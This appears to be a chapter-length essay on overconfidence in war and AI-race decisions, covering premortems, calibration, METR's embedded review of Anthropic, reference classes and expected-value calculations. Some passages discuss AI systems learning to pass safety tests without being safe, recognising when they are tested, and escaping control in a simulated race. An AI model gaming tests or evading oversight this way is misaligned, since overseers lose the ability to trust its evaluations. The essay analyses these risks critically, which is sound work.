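The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in the Harvard Business Review. His method has five steps:

1. The leader explains the plan to the team.
2. The leader tells everyone to imagine that the plan has failed badly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes alone, writing down possible reasons.
4. They take turns to read out one reason each, beginning with the manager, until they have shared them all.
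5. The manager uses the list to improve the plan.

A premortem makes it easier to criticise a plan, because the leader has asked people to imagine that it failed and explain why, so nobody has to be the only pessimist. This might have helped before the war with Iran, when Susie Wiles didn't think it was her place to voice her worries in front of others.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested premortems by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. Some did a premortem, while others used more familiar methods such as writing a critique or listing the plan's pros and cons. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. But nobody knew the plan's true chance of success, so the experiment can't show whether estimates became more accurate. A method that always lowers confidence will help people who are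 overconfident, but it will make estimates worse for those who are already accurate or too cautious.

Supporters of premortems often repeat a claim from Klein's article that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. Klein attributed it to a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. That study examined how people explained events, including how many reasons they gave and how concrete those reasons were. It didn't check the reasons against what later happened, so it can't show that people got better at identifying the correct ones.

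Mitchell and her colleagues also found that people explained an event more fully when they had to treat it as certain, whether it lay in the past or the future. Certainty mattered more than imagining oneself looking back. This supports Klein's instruction to say that the plan has failed rather than ask what might go wrong. But a longer list of reasons could contain more false alarms as well as more real dangers.

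### Two minutes of training

Friedman tested an even simpler method in his survey of national security officials, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Before starting, some randomly chosen officials read a short warning that earlier participants had been much too confident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. The warning included a chart of the earlier results, and officials spent an average of two minutes on it.

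The officials who read the warning had an average Brier score of 0.274, against 0.291 for those who didn't (lower is better). The difference was statistically significant, but it was only about two-fifths of the gap between 0.291 and 0.25, the score for answering 50 per cent every time. Friedman attributes 91 per cent of the improvement to greater caution rather than better knowledge of the world.

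Nobody knows whether the effect lasts, because each official took only one survey, immediately after reading the warning. Friedman also did not test whether the warning changed any real decisions. In the Good Judgment Project, an hour of online training produced a lasting improvement in forecasts of world events, but the forecasters were volunteers who did not have to act on their answers.

Most important decisions also involve groups. Friedman cites some studies in which discussion reduced individual errors and others in which discussion made them worse, especially when people already held similar views. If the benefit of his warning fades quickly, an organisation could still print it at the top of every paper that asks a leader for a decision.

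### Lebow's objection

Lebow thinks that efforts to prevent miscalculation focus too much on decision-making procedures, and that leaders' assumptions matter more. These assumptions often go unspoken, and a group that shares them can follow an excellent procedure and still reach a terrible conclusion.

The best reply is that a good procedure can expose an assumption. In 2002 American analysts asked whether Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. They concluded that it was, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Friedman argues that they should have estimated the chances of several explanations together, which would have made them take the rocket explanation more seriously. Lebow's own account also leaves room for better procedures, because one of the two main causes of miscalculation he identifies is that leaders and advisers fail to gather information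 and weigh the likely costs.

This reply has limits, because exposing an assumption helps a leader who hasn't noticed it much more than one who needs it to be true. Ball wrote down the assumptions behind the Vietnam policy and explained what was wrong with them, but the government sent the troops anyway.

Such a leader might be easier to restrain if he had agreed beforehand on what would prove him wrong. Trump expected Iran to give in before it closed the Strait of Hormuz. If his advisers had written that down, along with what the United States would do if tanker traffic stopped, he would have had to confront the mistake early in the war. He could still have ignored the agreement, but it would have been harder to pretend the plan was working.

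### A premortem on a decision to accelerate

Suppose an American president is about to approve a plan to double the computing power of a leading AI company and let AI systems do nearly all of its research. The planners imagine that two years have passed and the plan has failed. One possible failure for each part of the claim to win safely might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Why the plan failed | Warning sign |
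|---|---|---|
| Being first | A Chinese company stole the new methods and caught up | The Chinese lag on private tests falls below three months twice in a row |
| Being decisive | The AI designed superb weapons, but building them took longer than the lead lasted | Early AI-designed weapons take more than a year to reach the armed forces |
| Keeping control | Training taught the AI to pass safety tests but not to behave safely elsewhere | New models do much worse on safety tests they have never met than on familiar ones |
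| Rivals holding back | China thought it was about to be disarmed and attacked the data centres | China moves mobile missiles out of their bases and breaks off talks about AI incidents |

The planners could look for three of these signs before approving the plan. They could have outsiders write new safety tests, run the private comparison and time the production of an AI-designed drone. The sign about China is harder to use, because it might appear only after the plan had begun and because missiles also leave their bases for exercises. It would be safer to ask Chinese officials beforehand how they would interpret the project, although they would have reasons to exaggerate.

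Each warning sign needs a response and somebody with the authority to order it. The president could agree, for example, that if the lag falls below three months, automated research will stop until the company has fixed its security and an outside team has confirmed the fix. Agreeing only to review the plan would be too weak, since the review could approve it again.

The planners should also do a premortem on waiting. They might imagine that the United States held back and China, or a less careful American company, built superintelligence first. A premortem tends to lower confidence in whichever plan people examine, so using it only on the decision to accelerate would unfairly favour delay. A premortem also can't reveal a failure that nobody in the room can imagine.

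### Race simulations

A simulation lets players discover how their rivals might respond, which they can't learn from a list of failures. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising. Its 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. The team playing the United States cut off all chip exports to China, which made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The teams distrusted one another and put their resources into more capable AI and almost none into safety. In the simulated 2027, one team released a powerful system without being sure it was safe, and the system escaped and killed everyone.

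The game's designers think very powerful AI is coming soon and is likely to be dangerous, and they built those beliefs into the rules, so the ending is not evidence that a real race would end that way. The players' choices are more informative, because the rules allowed them to cooperate and invest in safety. But this was one session, and the moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher, wanted the players to feel how quickly things could go wrong.

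Players can object freely to a team's strategy, but they see only the information the designers provide, and no government has to act on the result. Simulations at the White House were closer to decision-makers. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, told TIME that he began a series of planning exercises in 2022 to prepare for AGI. Officials from several departments met in the Situation Room and played American and Chinese moves against each other.

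The details remain classified, so outsiders can't check the assumptions. Sullivan came to think that AI might well go catastrophically wrong. His successors did not share that view, and the next administration did not have to act on anything his officials had learned.

A government could learn more by running the same simulation many times and changing one thing each time, such as whether players know how large the American lead is. It could also ask players to write down their odds of success before each turn. Comparing these estimates with the results would show whether players were overconfident within the game, though people may behave differently in a real conflict.

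### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Evaluators inside a company can examine real facts instead of the invented ones used in simulations. In September 2026, Amodei offered outside evaluators continuous access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. He wants them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had begun receiving this access.

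EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received desks, company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides which information falls into those categories.

METR's power as an outside reviewer varied between reviews that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR (2026) had far less information for its review of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, than for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

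| Review | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of misaligned AI, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto publication or redact any part (it did neither) |
| Speed of AI research, November | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November | The model, through remote access, and some company information | Review and edit METR's text |

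Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks to study research speed. They held about 15 interviews and accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its AI. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

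Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information could help other developers move faster. That is a serious concern, since publishing a faster way to build AI would intensify the race, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets.

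Even with the redactions, the access revealed uncertainty that outsiders could not otherwise have known about. In August Anthropic had publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

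The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public statement had removed most of the doubt. Similarly, the 30 per cent estimate for the Bay of Pigs landing reached Kennedy as "a fair chance". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, and also judged that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

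METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By November, METR thought that such a speed-up was under way.

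Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has still criticised Anthropic in public, but the criticism has so far done Anthropic little harm, so nobody knows how either organisation would behave if METR wanted to stop an important model.

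*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a problem that more independence would not solve. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and good results on a safety test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can debate it. The redactions prevent this for much of METR's most important work. One compromise would be to show the full evidence to officials who could act on it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena it.

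METR's staff are sincere dissenters, the kind Nemeth's research favours, and they can now see far more than most outsiders. But Anthropic doesn't have to slow down if METR objects. Five days after METR published its November reviews, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on the models it expected to build rather than on METR's view of the existing ones. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering topics such as funding, access and independence. A regulator could make the evaluators' findings binding by requiring a company to pause when they report a specified danger.

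## How large the discount should be

Better procedures and outside reviews can improve the evidence, but governments may have to decide before much of it arrives. If a leader puts the chance of winning safely at 90 per cent, an outsider then has to work out what odds to act on.

### What a confident statement is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Nobody has counted how many leaders sounded confident before they won or lost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95 per cent of eventual winners did, and 85 per cent of eventual losers. The ratio is

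0.95 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.12.

If half of all such leaders win, the odds of winning are 1 to 1 before anyone speaks. Multiplying by the ratio makes them 1.12 to 1, which is a probability of

1.12 ÷ 2.12 ≈ 0.53.

Hearing that the leader is confident therefore raises the outsider's estimate from 50 per cent to 53 per cent. If only 20 per cent of losers had sounded confident, the same statement would have raised it to 83 per cent.

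Confidence that nearly everyone expresses carries little information, but that doesn't make the claim false. The ratio is still slightly above 1, so a confident leader is slightly more likely to win than the average leader. Someone who lowers their estimate from 50 per cent to 30 merely because a leader sounds too sure is also making a mistake.

There are good reasons to expect a ratio close to 1. In *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg (2003) describes a study in which he and his colleagues compared technical, economic, psychological and political explanations for errors in cost and demand forecasts for transport projects. The political explanation fitted best. Some forecasters had "cooked" their figures to get projects started. People who do this will sound confident whether a project is good or bad. Flyvbjerg thinks companies selling shares to the public are not fundamentally different, and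 AI companies also need to attract investors. If their leaders exaggerate in public but judge soundly in private, their internal estimates would be much better evidence than their speeches.

It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If nearly all leaders who start wars expect to win, the win rate for war initiators is already the win rate for confident leaders. An outsider who starts from that rate should not raise it because a particular leader is confident, or lower it because leaders tend to be overconfident.

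### Combining a leader's estimate with a base rate

Leaders usually know something about their own case, so ignoring their estimates completely would discard useful information. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) suggests a way to combine such an estimate with a base rate. A forecaster chooses a reference class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate, judges how well such estimates predict results, and then moves the estimate towards the average.

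In their example, a publisher expects a novel to sell 12,000 copies, although similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80 per cent of the time. Since guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time, his predictive skill on a scale from 0 to 1 is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

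Kahneman and Tversky meant this correction for quantities such as sales, but it can also serve as a rough guide for odds. Suppose that the base rate for success is 50 per cent, a leader says 90, and the more confident of two leaders turns out to be the winner only 55 per cent of the time. Predictive skill is then 0.1, and the corrected estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 54 per cent. If the more confident leader won 90 per cent of the time, the estimate would be 82 per cent. A forecast of 90 per cent therefore needs a large discount when it comes from people whose confidence predicts little, such as the business owners who were about as confident when badly prepared as when well prepared, and a small one when it comes from people whose confidence has predicted success well.

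One objection to this method is that it will almost never predict an exceptional outcome, such as winning a race to superintelligence. Kahneman and Tversky reply that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by also predicting many that don't happen. They also admit that nobody had systematically tested their procedure.

### The dispute over reference classes

The size of the discount depends on the base rate, and people who disagree about AI can choose different ones. Lindley and Schildkraut found that initiators won 33 per cent of wars after 1945, while Wang and Ray found that initiators won 67 per cent of great-power wars in the twentieth century. Weighting the first figure at 70 per cent and the second at 30 per cent gives a base rate of 43 per cent. Reversing the weights gives 57 per cent.

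In 2005, Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued about whether past situations could supply a base rate for the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought none were similar enough, because the cases would have to be almost like repeated draws from the same bag. Hanson answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that useful comparisons don't need to meet such a strict condition. He suggested looking at past predictions of events that the predictors described as unprecedented.

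Hanson's class is a useful check on the idea that being unprecedented puts a forecast beyond criticism. But its members would be very hard to count, since people have forgotten most of the failed predictions. It would also include Douhet's forecast that bombers would win wars in days and the correct forecast that an atomic bomb would work, and an outsider would still have to decide which of these a forecast about superintelligence resembles more. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that choosing any class requires judging which cases are similar, so there is no single base rate that everyone must accept.

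Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against precise figures. An AI race differs from any past war more than most of those wars differ from one another, so a win rate of 33 or 67 per cent can't be carried over to it. But people who reject every comparison still need some basis for their odds, and a leader's own account of the plan is a poor one. *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) retells Kahneman's story of a team designing a school curriculum. Its members expected to finish a proposal in 18 to 30 months, but the project took eight years. After they made their estimates, Kahneman asked one of them, an expert on curricula, about similar teams. The expert recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years, though he hadn't used this knowledge in his own estimate.

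Kahneman and Tversky suggest comparing unlike projects by the relative size of past errors. A bridge and a computer system cost very different amounts, but both can go 50 per cent over budget. Wars and AI projects can be compared in the same way. By early December 2026, the war with Iran had lasted eight to ten times as long as Trump predicted. Todd found that when AI company leaders said "six months", a fairly good reading was six to 18 months, which is at most three times as long. This supports discounting developers' timetables less than presidents' timetables for war, though one war is hardly a fair sample.

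People can also choose their comparisons more carefully. Green and Armstrong describe how American officials who approved an oil refinery in Maine relied on only one comparison, the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. AI developers also have a short record without a disaster.

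Green and Armstrong tested a more disciplined method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over water. They asked experts to list as many similar cases as they could, rate how similar each was, and match its outcome to one on a list of possible outcomes. The researchers then derived each forecast by a fixed rule, normally choosing the outcome of the most similar case. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for unaided experts and 28 per cent for chance. Accuracy reached 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

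That is an improvement, but the method was still wrong more often than right overall, and it did worse than unaided judgement on the nurses' dispute. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) found in another test, of private-equity investments, that a whole reference class worked better than a few cases familiar to the decision-maker.

For an AI race, this suggests listing the comparisons before looking at what they imply, then weighting them separately for each part of the claim to win safely. The comparison with business founders may deserve most of the weight on whether a company will be first, and almost none on how China would react. Adding more comparisons won't help much if they overlap, as the two sets of wars do. If reasonable changes to the weights move the answer from 43 to 57 per cent, an outsider should report that range.

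### Recalibrating the four parts

A leader who is 90 per cent sure of each part of the claim is committed to about 66 per cent for the whole. In Friedman's survey, statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance were true 57 per cent of the time. Putting 57 per cent in place of every 90 gives

0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.11.

This 11 per cent is a stress test, not an estimate of anyone's chance of winning. It shows how badly the claim would fare if the leader's judgement were as poor as the officials' on every part. The officials were quickly answering survey questions, mostly about existing facts, and better forecasters need much smaller corrections. When the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project said 95 per cent, they were right about 85 per cent of the time. If each of the four parts has an 85 per cent chance, the whole has a 52 per cent chance. The cautious Canadian analysts'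 estimates would need correcting in the other direction.

The result also depends on how many parts the claim is split into, even though the facts stay the same. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* advises people to treat something they think is likely as closer to 60 per cent than 90, and to apply the same correction to other people's advice. A leader who is 90 per cent sure of the whole claim would drop to about 57 per cent after one correction. Splitting the claim into four parts and correcting each gives 11 per cent for the whole, and splitting it into eight gives 1 per cent.

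Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and put his chance at 2 per cent. Trump won, and although one result can't prove the estimate wrong, 2 per cent is about what six even chances in a row would give, and a candidate who survives the first few stages is probably stronger than he had seemed. Yudkowsky's main advice, quoted in the 2016 blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is to estimate each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and to imagine what one would have learned from those successes.

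Readers of research on overconfidence are especially likely to make this mistake, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*. By late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which required about an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and a 90 per cent chance of then surviving the party convention. Someone who had learned to distrust every 90 per cent estimate would have lowered both figures and made a less accurate forecast than the market.

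This is a good objection to the 11 per cent, but a weaker one to splitting up the claim to win safely. A sudden, decisive lead could make the parts about control and rivals harder, so imagining the earlier successes could lower the later estimates as well as raise them.

It is more defensible to lower only the estimates for which there is evidence of error. For the United States, the chance of being first stays at 90 per cent in the table, because American companies have led since 2023 and forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. All the discounted figures are illustrations.

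| Part of the claim | Stated | Light discount | Heavier discount | Reason for the discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States is first | 90% | 90% | 90% | None applied |
| Its lead is decisive | 90% | 75% | 60% | Earlier weapons often disappointed, and nuclear deterrence may survive |
| It keeps control | 90% | 80% | 70% | Developers misjudged how well they could contain weaker systems |
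| Rivals hold back | 90% | 80% | 70% | War leaders often misjudged how opponents would react |
| All four | 66% | 43% | 26% | |

A single company would also have to discount its confidence that it will be first. If its chance of being first were 40 per cent, its chance of winning safely would fall to 19 per cent with the lighter discount and 12 per cent with the heavier one.

### When inside evidence should override a base rate

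A base rate is most useful to someone who knows little about the case. Specific evidence should outweigh the base rate when projects heading for failure would rarely produce such evidence. Suppose that 80 per cent of AI systems that developers could control would pass a certain safety test, but only 20 per cent of those they couldn't control would. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a pass would raise the chance of keeping control from 50 per cent to 80. Passing three such tests, if they were independent, would raise it from 50 per cent to 98, and a pessimistic base rate would then hardly matter.

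But some AI systems can tell when people are testing them. If 70 per cent of the uncontrollable systems would also pass, the ratio falls to about 1.14 and a pass raises the chance only to 53 per cent. A pass is then about as informative as a confident speech. Repeating the test wouldn't help much, because a system that recognised it once would probably recognise it again.

Sticking to general expectations despite strong specific evidence can be as foolish as ignoring them. The physicists who calculated that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere did not need a base rate for new explosives. American intelligence analysts also had strong specific evidence in 1949, but they trusted old geological surveys over a chemical plant that was visibly supplying a Soviet bomb project.

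A good record on similar forecasts is another reason to give inside judgement more weight. Kahneman and Tversky cite weather forecasters whose ranges for the next day's temperature contained the actual temperature almost exactly as often as they should have. AI developers could build such a record by predicting their next model's test scores, but they could not build one for predictions about controlling a superintelligence.

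Feeling that a project is unique is not enough to justify a smaller discount, because Kahneman and Tversky think that knowing a case in detail, or being deeply involved in it, makes people more likely to overlook what happened in similar cases. A leader who claims to be an exception should therefore name a difference that outsiders can check and explain why it would have prevented the earlier failures. For example, outsiders can easily check whether a project has more chips, but having more chips doesn't address concerns about controlling the AI.

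### What the discount does to a decision

Lower odds matter only if they change what somebody should do. Suppose a government values a safe victory at 1, an agreed slower path at 0.7, a rival's victory at 0.3 and a catastrophe at 0. It believes that racing has an 80 per cent chance of a safe victory, a 15 per cent chance of a rival's victory and a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is then worth

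0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.845.

That is more than the 0.7 it would get from a slower path that was certain to hold, so no agreement could tempt it. If an outsider discounts the odds to 50, 30 and 20 per cent, racing is worth

0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.59.

Restraint may also fail. Suppose a broken agreement always ends in a rival's victory. If the agreement has an 80 per cent chance of holding, restraint is worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which is slightly better than racing at the discounted odds. At 60 per cent it is worth 0.54, which is slightly worse. The two options are equal at 72.5 per cent.

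An outsider who discounts the racers' confidence and accepts the negotiators' 80 per cent will therefore recommend restraint. If she also cuts the negotiators' figure to 60 per cent, she will recommend racing. People who want an agreement have their own reasons to believe it will hold, and the record of past agreements is mixed. American microbiologists kept to their 1974 suspension of risky research, but the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons programme after joining the treaty banning such weapons. Ways to detect cheating would be better evidence than the negotiators' optimism that an agreement will hold.

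The result also depends on where the lost probability goes. The discount took 30 percentage points from victory and gave half to a rival's victory and half to catastrophe. Racing would be worth 0.635 if all 30 points went to the rival's victory, which is more than the 0.62 for restraint, but only 0.545 if they all went to catastrophe. Win rates from past wars can't determine the split, because they measure how often leaders failed and not how often an AI race would end in a loss of control.

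So far, a catastrophe has counted as only 0.3 worse than a rival's victory, which many people would think absurdly mild. In the next table, a catastrophe counts as worse still, and everything else is unchanged.

| Value of a catastrophe | Racing at the stated odds | Racing at the discounted odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.845 | 0.59 |
| −1 | 0.795 | 0.39 |
| −5 | 0.595 | −0.41 |
| −10 | 0.345 | −1.41 |

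The value of restraint stays at 0.62 or 0.54, depending on how likely the agreement is to hold. At the discounted odds, racing is worse than restraint in both cases if a catastrophe is worth less than −0.25. At the stated odds, racing is better than restraint under the more reliable agreement unless a catastrophe is worth less than −4.5.

These calculations overstate the value of restraint, because a rival that breaks an agreement and races alone might also lose control. If the rival had a 20 per cent chance of losing control when racing alone, and a catastrophe were worth −10, an agreement with a 60 per cent chance of holding would be worth −0.28. This is still far better than the −1.41 expected from racing at the discounted odds, but worse than the 0.345 a government would expect from racing if it trusted its own odds. With a catastrophe that bad, most of the disagreement is about whether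 racing has a 5 or a 20 per cent chance of causing one.
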